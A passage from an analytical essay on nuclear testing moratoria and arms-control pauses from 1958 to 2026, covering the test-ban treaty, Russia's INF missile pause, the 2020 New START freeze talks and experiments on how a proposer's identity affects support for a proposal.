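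Kennedy's remedy does not quite address his complaint, however, because the inspections under discussion in Geneva were meant to detect explosions. A team visiting the site of a suspicious tremor would have learned nothing about Khrushchev's plans for the autumn. To guard against a sudden resumption, the two sides would have needed a longer notice period or observers at the test sites, and the pause included neither.

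The governments eventually avoided the inspection problem by leaving out the tests that were hardest to detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the nuclear powers kept testing underground. Mutual restraint on underground tests did not return for almost thirty years.

### The six leaders' appeal

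The next serious push came from countries outside the dispute. On 22 May 1984, Palme and the leaders of India, Mexico, Tanzania, Greece and Argentina signed an appeal for an immediate freeze that included tests, with reductions to follow. The group Parliamentarians for World Order had spent a year preparing the appeal, according to Pendergrast (1984), in *Non-aligned nations urge disarmament*. The initiative began as the Four Continent Peace Initiative but soon became known as the Five Continent Peace Initiative.

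The parliamentarians also wanted to change how the superpowers bargained. A group of experts would draft one text and circulate it among all the nuclear states for comments, rather than each side making proposals and slowly giving ground. Because neither superpower would have written the text, neither would appear to be yielding to the other when it accepted a change. This was a sensible answer to the suspicion that had met the Palme Commission's call, but nobody tried it with the nuclear powers.

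Washington, Moscow and London were selective in what they endorsed in their replies. The American government said it favoured peace but opposed any kind of freeze. The British government took much the same position. In a written answer of December 1984, the Foreign Office minister said that Britain shared the leaders' conviction that there must never be another world war, a sentiment no government could have rejected (Hansard, 1984). He thought negotiated, balanced reductions would do more for security than a freeze.

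The Soviet reply was the warmest and by far the longest. In *Letter dated 1 June 1984 from the Permanent Representative*, Troyanovsky (1984) sent the UN a statement in which the Soviet government said the six leaders' ideas "follow the very same trend" as its own freeze programme. That programme included an end to the growth of arsenals, to new types of weapon and to the production of bomb material for missiles. The reply could easily be mistaken for acceptance, but the Soviet government never accepted the appeal as it stood. Moscow also said its proposals for reductions could go ahead once the obstacles to discussing them were removed, and it blamed those obstacles on Washington, which was deploying missiles in Western Europe.

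The statement called for a moratorium on "all nuclear-missile testing", which may not mean a halt to nuclear explosions. The phrase may just be a loose translation, as Moscow had already proposed a treaty against all nuclear-weapon tests in October 1982, a proposal listed in the contents of *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986). But proposing to negotiate a treaty is different from calling for an immediate halt, and the Soviet Union went on testing for another year after praising the appeal.

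Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, answered more candidly. He told parliament that he had probably been expected to sign, and that he agreed with the general thrust but could hardly endorse some of the specifics unless Reagan changed his policies.

All these governments found something to praise, but none of them stopped anything as a result. The Soviet reply turned out to be the best guide to later conduct, since Moscow stopped testing fourteen months afterwards. But no one could have predicted that from its wording alone in June 1984, when the same government was promising to deploy more SS-20s.

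### The Soviet pause of 1985

Gorbachev's halt began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In January 1986 he extended it to the end of March, and he then promised not to test after that until the United States did. The United States tested in April, and the Soviet Union declared itself free to resume but did not. In May, after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, Gorbachev renewed the halt until 6 August, and in August he renewed it until 1 January 1987.

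The United States carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime. Besides complaining that the Soviet Union had just finished its own test series, the Reagan administration gave two main reasons for declining. It said nobody could reliably verify a halt. It also said the United States needed tests to check that existing warheads worked and to develop new ones for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so a complete ban would have to wait for deep reductions.

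The two reasons are hard to reconcile, because if the country needs tests anyway, better verification would not make a pause acceptable. By 1986 there was a chance to see which reason mattered more.

In October 1985 the six leaders had asked both superpowers to suspend tests for twelve months and had offered to help verify the pause. Meeting in Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986, they specified that their experts would work with American and Soviet experts at the test sites and help run monitoring stations elsewhere in both countries. (Ingvar Carlsson now represented Sweden, after Palme's assassination that February.) Gorbachev welcomed the offer. The United States turned it down and kept refusing to suspend its own tests.

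The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group in New York, got further. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986, and by July American seismologists were recording tremors at the first of three stations in Kazakhstan, each about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. No foreigners had monitored the site from so close before. The stations worked well technically, because vibrations travel far through the region's hard rock and small explosions would have stood out. Matching stations around the Nevada site took longer to arrange.

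The project weakened the argument that Moscow would never let foreigners check its compliance. That August, the US House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union also stopped and accepted monitoring stations. Reagan opposed the measure, and Congress dropped it before he met Gorbachev in Iceland in October. The administration's position on testing did not change, which suggests that the need for tests was its decisive reason for refusing to stop.

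But three stations around one site could not verify the whole Soviet pause. The Soviet Union had another test site in the Arctic, and the seismologists were guests who could be sent home. When Soviet testing resumed, their hosts had them switch off the instruments during explosions. The stations could therefore confirm a pause only while the Soviet government cooperated.

In December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987 and the Soviet Union on 26 February. This pause ended in a much more orderly way than the one that ended in 1961. The Soviet government had stated its condition in advance and waited until it was met, and nobody accused it of deceit.

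Reagan thought the pause was propaganda. In a collection that a Soviet state publisher brought out in English during the pause, Potyarkin and Kortunov insist that the Soviet struggle for disarmament "is not propaganda rhetoric". A page or so later they give the public a special role in Soviet disarmament policy, and say that the idea of disarmament can become a material force once it takes hold of the masses. The Soviet government certainly had an audience in mind. But its military gave up nineteen months of testing, and a government that wanted only publicity could have ended the pause after the first five.

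### The pauses of the 1990s and the treaty

The Soviet Union had largely stopped testing before it announced a halt. A protest movement in Kazakhstan had made the main test site very hard to use, and the last Soviet test was in the Arctic on 24 October 1990. It involved eight charges with a combined force of 70 kilotons, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026). On 5 October 1991, Gorbachev announced a one-year halt in the same speech that answered Bush's cuts in short-range weapons. The Soviet Union broke up within three months, but Russia kept to the pause and extended it. France suspended its tests in the Pacific in April 1992, at first only until the end of that year.

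In the United States, Congress took the initiative. In 1992 it attached a halt in testing to a spending bill. President Bush disliked the halt, but the bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed it a month before the election. The law stopped American tests for nine months, until 1 July 1993. It then allowed up to fifteen tests over about three years, mainly to make warheads safer. From 30 September 1996 it allowed none unless another country tested.

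President Bill Clinton's advisers disagreed about whether to use the fifteen tests, and in July 1993 he decided to use none for the time being. He extended the halt to September 1994, then for another year. In January 1995 he extended it until a test-ban treaty entered into force. Britain had to stop as well because it tested in Nevada. Negotiations on the treaty began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing UN-backed forum in Geneva.

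The end of the Cold War probably explains more of this than the terms of any declaration. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the same powers also stopped making bomb material in those years, and no treaty followed. The test ban was also helped by several factors that were missing in 1958 and 1985, some of which were features of the pauses.

The most important difference was probably the expiry rule in the American law. When Eisenhower's pause expired, the United States was free to test, so supporters of the pause had to win the argument again each time. The 1992 law allowed only a limited number of tests before a cutoff date, and the president had to send Congress a plan and a justification for each year's tests. If nobody acted, the law led towards a permanent halt. Short renewals of the pause therefore helped its supporters more than they had in 1959, because each one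 used up part of the period in which testing was still legal.

The date also helped the diplomats. In spring 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries to do without nuclear weapons, met to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. The nuclear powers badly wanted the extension, and in return they promised to finish the test ban by the end of 1996. Eisenhower's negotiators had never faced a deadline with consequences for missing it.

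By then the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and the Soviet Union more than seven hundred, and neither had an urgent series of tests waiting. The American weapons laboratories received a well-funded programme to maintain old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. This removed much of the reliability argument for testing, which had counted heavily in 1985. It also gave scientists interesting work during the pause, which Kennedy had thought impossible.

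France and China were less ready to stop, and hurried to finish testing before the expected halt, as other states had in the autumn of 1958. In June 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series, and France set off six explosions between September and January before stopping for good. China tested throughout the negotiations, and its last explosion was on 29 July 1996, eleven days before the talks closed.

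The response was different in the 1990s. Clinton had made his first extension conditional on no other country testing, and China tested in October 1993. He had the Energy Department prepare to resume testing, but renewed the pause anyway in March 1994. Russia did not leave over the French tests either, although Moscow had complained bitterly about French tests in 1961. A strict reciprocity condition would have ended the pause twice before the treaty was ready. Eisenhower had shown similar patience in November 1958, and without such patience both of the pauses that the two superpowers joined would have failed early. The risk is that a rival will mistake patience for weakness, but Washington could tolerate a few Chinese or French tests in the 1990s because they did little to alter the military balance.

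The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, nearly failed at the last step. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so when India objected, the talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996, as IPPNW recounts. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September.

The treaty becomes binding only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Clinton had extended the American pause until the treaty entered into force, which has never happened. So the treaty gave the pauses a common definition and a monitoring system and removed their end dates, but it did not really replace them.

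### Where the restraint stands in late 2026

Ratifications from nine of the 44 countries are still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Even so, countries have mostly refrained from testing. They conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and have conducted fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea.

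It came under serious strain on 29 October 2025, when President Donald Trump said he had told the Department of War, the new name for the Pentagon, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that nuclear explosions are the Department of Energy's job. Some people thought he meant missile tests, which is plausible because Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said that there would be no underground nuclear explosions, according to Mail.ru's *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний*.

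Trump has also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion at its old Lop Nur test site in June 2020. In October 2026 the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, published *The CTBT at 30*, in which its director, Daryl Kimball, judged the seismic data on that event inconclusive. He said that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against either country.

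The allegation concerns the weakest point of the arrangement, which is detecting very small explosions. The treaty's monitoring network is working, and Kimball considers it more effective than the negotiators had expected. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, says it can detect a relatively small weapon test anywhere. He was talking about a country developing a bomb, which would need an explosion of some size. An experienced nuclear power can learn something from a much smaller one, which might escape detection or pass for an earthquake, according to Arms Control Association remarks. The treaty allows short-notice inspections to settle such cases, but only after it enters into force.

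The five main nuclear powers agree that the treaty forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. By that standard, the secret Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961 would count as violations. The definition is better than the one Eisenhower worked with, but outsiders can't verify compliance at the lowest yields. If the United States tested "on an equal basis" with what it believes China did, the rest of the world might have trouble detecting those tests too.

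Russia's response has been consistent. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia did not plan to depart from its obligations under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another member carried out a nuclear test. The Associated Press reported that a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also said Russia would resume testing only if Washington did so first. The tone had sharpened by September 2026, when the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium, according to Taisia Zakharova (2026) in *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*. In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged all nuclear states to keep strictly to their voluntary moratoria, but thought it too optimistic to rule out new tests, Comănescu reported.

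Russia's promise takes nearly the same form as the Soviet one of August 1959, which Moscow kept for two years and then broke. A stronger reason to expect restraint is that the United States, which has threatened new tests, has the most to lose from them. It has conducted about half of all nuclear tests, so the halt preserves its lead in knowledge. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. China, which tested only 45 times, would probably gain most. The usual objection to a pause is that it favours whoever is ahead, which in this case gives Washington a reason to keep it. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also expected reciprocal tests and an arms race if anyone resumed testing.

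No state had openly resumed testing by late November 2026, and there were modest efforts to improve verification. On 30 September NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to get better at recognising small nuclear tests. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. Kimball's group has recommended voluntary measures at the old test sites since 2005, when some governments dismissed the idea as premature. If the visits include the test sites, they could settle some of the doubts about Lop Nur before the treaty enters into force.

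Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

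## Does it matter who endorses a pause, and which part of it?

Edward Heath objected to the Palme Commission's halt partly because he thought the idea had come from Moscow. A few years later, the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues measured how much support a proposal can lose to that kind of suspicion. They asked pedestrians in the United States about the same plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers, but told some that it came from Reagan, others that it came from Gorbachev, and the rest that it came from unspecified policy analysts.

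According to Surf Wiki's *Reactive devaluation*, 90 per cent of people judged the plan even-handed or favourable to the United States when they thought it was Reagan's, compared with 80 per cent when they thought it was the analysts' and 44 per cent when they thought it was Gorbachev's. The terms were close to ones Gorbachev had actually offered. Ross and Stillinger called the effect reactive devaluation, and *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) treats it as one of the barriers that keep opponents from settling.

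Surf Wiki gives no sample size. The gap between Reagan and Gorbachev is so wide that it would rarely arise by chance, even with only twenty people in each group. The 10-point gap between Reagan and the analysts would need nearly a hundred people in each group to be reliable. So the study is good evidence that a rival's name hurts a proposal, but weak evidence that a friendly name helps.

It is also unclear whether these pedestrians were making a mistake. Someone who can't judge missile counts may sensibly suppose that Gorbachev would not offer a plan that hurt the Soviet Union. To separate prejudice from reasonable inference, the researchers would have had to explain the consequences of the terms and see whether the author's name still affected people's answers. Foreign ministry officials have staff to work out those consequences, so they may rely less on the name than pedestrians do. The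 question was also about fairness, which is not quite the same as support.

### Hawks at home, doves abroad

Later experiments varied the reputation of the leader making a peaceful gesture. In 2017 Mattes and Weeks (2018) asked 1,200 Americans about an imaginary president facing a tense rivalry with China in 2027. Some read that he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and others read that he changed nothing. The gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if he was known as a dove, but by only 12 if he was known as a hawk.

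The respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval, while the dove was still worse off than if he had done nothing. Voters seem to reason that a hawk would make such a gesture only if it served the country. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, called the earlier evidence for a hawk's advantage mixed, but found such an advantage in their own experiments.

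That advantage disappears, and sometimes reverses, when the other side makes the gesture. In two experiments in 2021, about 4,600 Americans considered whether the United States should close some of its Arctic bases if a Russian leader had already closed some of his.

| Local military balance | Russian bases closed | Would close US bases in return | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
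| United States ahead | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States ahead | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| United States behind | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points, possibly chance |
| United States behind | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

People trusted the dove more in every version, but when the United States was behind and would stay behind, trust hardly affected their answer. The comparison between the upper and lower halves of the table is a little rough, because the two experiments used different samples, taken a month apart. Still, the military balance seems to have mattered at least as much as the leader's reputation, which fits the old objection that a pause favours whoever is ahead.

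Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, explains how both findings can be true. Leaders who have to win elections need credibility with voters, which hawks have more of, while leaders who don't face elections can act on dovish preferences, and foreign governments find an eager partner attractive. His two cases are Reagan with Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Reagan is a good example of the hawk, because he launched the largest peacetime build-up in American history and also signed the only treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons (Fischer, *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces*). But both cases pair an elected hawk with an unelected dove, and both succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often other pairings fail.

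### The price of an endorsement

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, studied how American presidents get arms treaties through the Senate. They used a mathematical model and four historical cases, not a survey. In the model, the president knows whether the rival will keep the treaty, but most senators do not. Each politician cares about the resources left over after military spending, and about the country's share of some prize that it disputes with the rival:

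payoff = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + n)

Here m is the fraction of its resources that the country spends on its forces, n is the rival's fraction, and g is how much the politician values the prize. Hawks have a higher g.

Suppose Arvenia and Belmark, the two invented states, each spend 10 per cent of their resources on their forces, and a treaty would cut both to 5 per cent. If Belmark cheats, it stays at 10. These are the payoffs for two possible presidents of Arvenia:

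| President of Arvenia | No treaty | Treaty, Belmark complies | Treaty, Belmark cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.4) | 1.100 | 1.150 | 1.083 |
| Dove (g = 0.25) | 1.025 | 1.075 | 1.033 |

The hawk wants the treaty only if Belmark will comply. The dove wants it even if Belmark cheats, because she values the savings more than what Arvenia would lose. A legislator who knows nothing about Belmark's intentions can therefore treat the hawk's signature, but not the dove's, as evidence that Belmark will comply.

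A dovish president can get round this by winning over a defence specialist in the legislature who knows the facts and would not want a bad treaty. The specialist may want something in return, usually military spending that the treaty doesn't limit. In the model, the endorsement is still informative, because the specialist would demand more for backing a treaty that the rival was going to break, and the other legislators can see how much the president conceded.

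In 1979 Jimmy Carter, a Democrat with a dovish reputation, offered more defence spending to win Senate approval for SALT II, a treaty limiting strategic weapons. Senator Sam Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and Carter had asked for 3 per cent. On 12 December Carter announced about 4 per cent, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month and he withdrew the treaty. In 2010 Barack Obama won Senate approval for New START by 71 votes to 26, after promising 85 billion dollars over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons. Only 32 per cent of the Republicans who voted supported him. His Republican predecessor, George W. Bush, had won unanimous approval for a similar treaty with almost no concessions.

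Four treaties are a small sample, and relations with Moscow were worse in both of the Democrats' cases. Nunn also fits the model awkwardly, because his voting record puts him slightly to the left of the senator whose vote would have decided the matter, and in the model such a specialist endorses a sound treaty without getting anything in return. But the main idea is persuasive, and it applies to pauses too, because a president who can declare a moratorium without a Senate vote still has to convince people that the rival will observe it.

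### Russia's missile pause, 2019 to 2025

Russia's offer of a missile pause after the INF Treaty tested all of this under bad conditions. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) recounts that the American government began to complain publicly in 2014 that Russia was violating the treaty with a new medium-range missile. The missile was the 9M729, a truck-launched cruise missile that Russia said could fly 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's lower limit of 500. By 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile as well as tested it.

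On 1 February 2019 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The 9M729 was probably not the only reason. Gassert and colleagues note that the United States and Russia both felt constrained by the treaty while China and North Korea developed such missiles.

The European allies' support for the American accusation was rather hesitant at first. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, regretted the American decision to leave but also criticised Russia for failing to answer the allegations. But in December 2018, the NATO foreign ministers declared that Russia had deployed a missile that broke the treaty.

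President Putin said in February 2019 that Russia would not place intermediate-range missiles in Europe or any other region unless the United States placed its own there first. In September he wrote to ask NATO members and other governments to observe the same moratorium. Russia's pause was unilateral and had no end date, and the invitation set no deadline for a reply. Unlike the Dutch cabinet in 1985, no government had to decide by a particular day.

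NATO said within days that the offer was not credible, because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. NATO was right on the central point. A halt at existing levels would have left Russia with several battalions of 9M729s and NATO with nothing comparable, much as Brezhnev's 1981 proposal would have preserved the SS-20s. Russia also denied that the 9M729 was an intermediate-range missile, so a pause on Russian terms might not have covered the weapon that caused the dispute.

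Russia, in turn, complained that the launchers at American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States denied this, but sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a land-based Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family. The test made Russia's demand for inspections harder to dismiss, although it did not prove that the European sites could fire Tomahawks.

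President Emmanuel Macron of France gave a more open reply. In November 2019, alongside Stoltenberg in Paris, he said that France had not accepted the moratorium but that the allies should not dismiss it outright as a basis for discussion. He wanted Europeans to take part in talks about missiles aimed at Europe. He also took those missiles seriously, and complained a few months later that most Europeans were unaware of the new Russian threat.

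### The inspection terms and the end of the pause

Putin improved the offer on 26 October 2020. He still insisted that the 9M729 had complied with the treaty, but he was now willing to keep it out of the European part of Russia if NATO kept the formerly banned missiles out of Europe. He also proposed that Russian inspectors visit the American missile-defence sites in Europe and that Western inspectors visit bases in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm that no 9M729s were there.

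The geographical limit offered more protection than the one Brezhnev observed in 1982, because the 9M729 had a shorter range than the SS-20. Western estimates put the 9M729's range at about 2,500 kilometres, too short to reach Berlin from beyond the Urals. But the launchers were mobile and could have returned within days.

The proposed inspections were much less generous. Russia would have seen the sites that worried it most, while NATO would have seen a region where Western reports had not placed the missile. NATO did not accept the offer.

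The two sides came closest in January 2022, when Russian troops were already gathering around Ukraine. Russia had demanded security guarantees that included limits on these missiles. In a confidential reply published by the Spanish newspaper El País, the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that there were no Tomahawks in Romania and Poland. In return it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choice, which would have corrected the weakness of the Kaliningrad plan. Russian officials had already said that Washington could not pick and choose among their demands. On 17 February, a week before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian Foreign Ministry complained in writing that the Americans had picked out the convenient topics and twisted them to their own advantage.

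The pause nominally continued. In April 2024 the United States sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines, and in July it announced plans to station such missiles in Germany from time to time, starting in 2026. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that the country no longer considered itself bound by it. Russia had deployed Oreshniks in Belarus by the end of the year.

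Russia had announced its condition in advance and waited more than a year after the launcher reached the Philippines. This resembles the Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1987. But the 2019 condition applied region by region, so a launcher in the Philippines should have freed Russia to deploy only in Asia. The Americans had so far brought such equipment to Europe only for exercises.

In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 missile at Ukraine more than twenty times since August, and that one had flown over 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the missile can fly much farther than the 480 kilometres Russia claimed, and the accusation on which NATO based its refusal was true.

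### Why did NATO refuse?

One possible reason is that NATO treated the proposer's identity as a sign of whom the pause would favour. The pedestrians in Stillinger's study seem to have reasoned this way, and Western officials had done so for decades. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms negotiators, thought it essential to avoid moratoria because they had tended to benefit the Soviets, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. He based this view on experience, or believed he did, rather than rejecting moratoria automatically.

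But the missile case can't show that Putin's name did much harm, because the terms were lopsided anyway. Stronger evidence would be a government that refused fair terms from a rival and then accepted them from someone else. The history of the INF Treaty suggests instead that a strong enough interest can outweigh distrust of whoever proposed the terms. Brezhnev scorned Reagan's proposal that neither side should have these missiles, but Gorbachev accepted it in 1987, while Reagan was still president. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, and Pershing II missiles could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes. Gorbachev later wrote that the treaty had "removed a pistol held to our head", as Gassert and colleagues quote him.

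NATO may also have judged the offer by how little it required of Moscow. A party that accepts only the terms that are easy for it looks as if it is seeking an advantage, and the Kaliningrad inspections are a good example. Moscow's complaint about convenient topics in February 2022 is an example from the other side, though a government about to invade its neighbour may simply have wanted a grievance. In the Arctic experiments, Americans were more willing to reciprocate when the Russian leader closed most of his bases than when he closed one, which partly supports this explanation.

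However, a gesture that involves sacrifice also changes the military balance, and that change may be what persuaded people. If the sacrifice had worked mainly as proof of sincerity, it should have helped hawks more than doves, since people doubted the hawks more, but the gap between them did not shrink significantly. The sincerity explanation would also be weaker if parties that at first backed only the easy terms went on to accept the demanding ones fairly often. Some may hold back for innocent reasons, such as needing a parliament's consent for the rest.

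The remaining suspicion is that Russia wanted to divide the allies. Putin wrote to governments individually, and Russian officials singled out Macron's answer for praise. In January 2022 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, again wrote to Western ministers separately, this time about European security in general, and asked for separate replies. NATO and the European Union each answered collectively, which suggests that they saw the danger. But a split can't explain NATO's original refusal, which came in September 2019, two months before Macron's remarks in Paris. The disagreement could at most have hardened NATO's existing position. A better test would compare NATO's response to an offer that every ally except the United States liked with its response to one that all of them disliked equally. If NATO treated both alike, the fear of division would not matter much.

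I think the best-supported of these explanations is that the terms required little, because that accounts for what NATO disliked in both 2019 and 2020.

### Can partial support grow into full support?

One can reasonably argue for welcoming a partial endorsement. Governments have sometimes borrowed Charles Osgood's theory of step-by-step restraint. He wanted to break what the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) called a "two-nation waiting game", in which each side does nothing and tries to make the other concede. A party that accepts one term has at least stopped waiting. The two sides can carry out that term, learn whether the other keeps its word, and argue about the rest with better information, whereas insisting on every term at once usually leaves them with no agreement.

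The missile dispute offers some evidence for this view. In 2019 Russia proposed a pause with no inspection plan, and NATO refused. In 2020 Russia added inspections in the wrong place, and in 2022 the United States accepted the idea of inspections and asked for better places. Each answer was partial, but together they produced a plan that inspectors could have carried out. The allies' support for the American accusation also grew during 2018, from "plausible" to certain. Because of the war in Ukraine, no one found out whether the missile talks would have gone further, and Moscow quite possibly never meant them to.

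Partial support is much more useful when the supporter says what would win the rest of it. Nunn gave Carter a figure for the defence budget, so Carter could decide whether the treaty was worth that much spending. Macron was more encouraging than his allies but named no terms on which France would join, so Russia had little to respond to. One can also ask the AI companies that have backed parts of a training pause what would win their full support.

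Even a supporter who has stated their terms may ask for more, or may accept the concession and then withdraw. Obama's officials had at least thirty exchanges with Senator Jon Kyl, the Republicans' negotiator on New START, and raised the promised spending on nuclear weapons from 80 to 85 billion dollars. Kyl still withdrew his support in November 2010. Obama kept the money in the package and used it to win over another Republican, Bob Corker, and the Senate approved the treaty in December.

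## Why did the one-year offers on US and Russian strategic weapons fail to hold?

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not ready for use. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, notes in its guide *The New START Treaty* (2026) that the treaty did not cover missile defences or tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges. It also did not limit warheads in storage.

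In September 2020 the treaty's count was 1,457 warheads for the United States and 1,447 for Russia, according to SIPRI, so a pause would have favoured neither side in those weapons. The imbalances were in what the treaty did not cover. The US Defense Department thought that Russia had up to 2,000 tactical warheads, while the United States kept only about 150 nuclear bombs in Europe. Russia also had no missile defences equal to America's.

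New START was due to expire in February 2021, and the two presidents could extend it by up to five years. In December 2019 Putin said he would extend it without preconditions. The Trump administration wanted a wider agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2020) describes how the administration's demands changed. Marshall Billingslea, the US negotiator, first suggested that the US would not extend the treaty unless China joined the talks. China refused because it had far fewer weapons. By August 2020 Billingslea wanted Russia to sign a framework for a new treaty on all warheads, with stricter checks and a way for China to join later.

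Russia wanted to discuss missile defence, weapons in space and long-range conventional missiles, and argued that any multilateral treaty should include Britain and France. Each government mainly asked for limits on what the other had more of. They set up working groups that summer but could not agree on what some of the groups should discuss.

### October 2020

A month before the US presidential election, Washington cut its demands to a short extension of New START paired with a freeze on all nuclear warheads, including stored and tactical ones. On 2 October Robert O'Brien, the US national security adviser, met his Russian counterpart in Geneva and left believing that Russia would accept. Billingslea met the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, in Helsinki on 5 October. The same day the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that New START "is going to die", according to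 the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal*.

On 13 October, Billingslea announced a "gentleman's agreement" at the highest levels. Ryabkov called the American freeze proposal unacceptable and said that if the Americans needed something to report to their superiors before the election, "they will not get it" (Defense News, 2020).

Three days later Putin proposed extending the treaty "unconditionally for at least a year" and did not mention a freeze. O'Brien rejected this within hours as a "non-starter". He said Washington had already offered a one-year extension in exchange for a cap on all warheads.

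On 20 October, Russia's Foreign Ministry offered to extend New START for a year and to make a political commitment to freeze warhead numbers for the same period, provided the United States added no further demands. The State Department welcomed the offer the same day and said it was ready to meet immediately "to finalize a verifiable agreement". Russia regarded verification as the kind of further demand it had ruled out.

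| Position | Extend New START | Freeze all warheads | Check the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 13 October | For some period | Yes | Yes |
| Putin, 16 October | At least one year | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Russian Foreign Ministry, 20 October | One year | One year | No added conditions |
| State Department, 20 October | One year | One year | Required |

On 21 October the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said that Russia had agreed to the freeze "in principle". Ryabkov complained the next day that the Americans wanted "verification for the verification's sake". He counted the one-year extension and the freeze as two Russian concessions and asked Washington to drop its monitoring demand in return. The two sides were still exchanging documents on 27 October and O'Brien was optimistic on the 28th, but Trump lost the election on 3 November.

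Both governments supported a one-year freeze, but Moscow meant a promise, while Washington meant a promise that inspectors could eventually check. *New START Deal to Wait for Biden* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reported that they had also not agreed on what counted as a warhead. This is a clear case of selective endorsement, because the two sides accepted the same activity and the same length but never the same terms.

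The gap between the two sides' positions may have been narrower than it sounded. A senior American official told the Wall Street Journal that Washington wanted both sides to declare their warhead totals and accept monitors outside warhead factories. The monitors did not have to be in place at the start, and Russia only had to agree to technical talks on how to introduce them, according to Reif and Bugos (2020), in *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election*. If that official was right, even the American version could have run for much of its year without monitors. In November, Lavrov described a harsher demand, that Russia recount and classify its warheads and accept immediate control of its factories. He said American inspectors had sat outside Russian military plants in the 1990s, and "there is no coming back to this system". It is unclear which account of the American terms was accurate.

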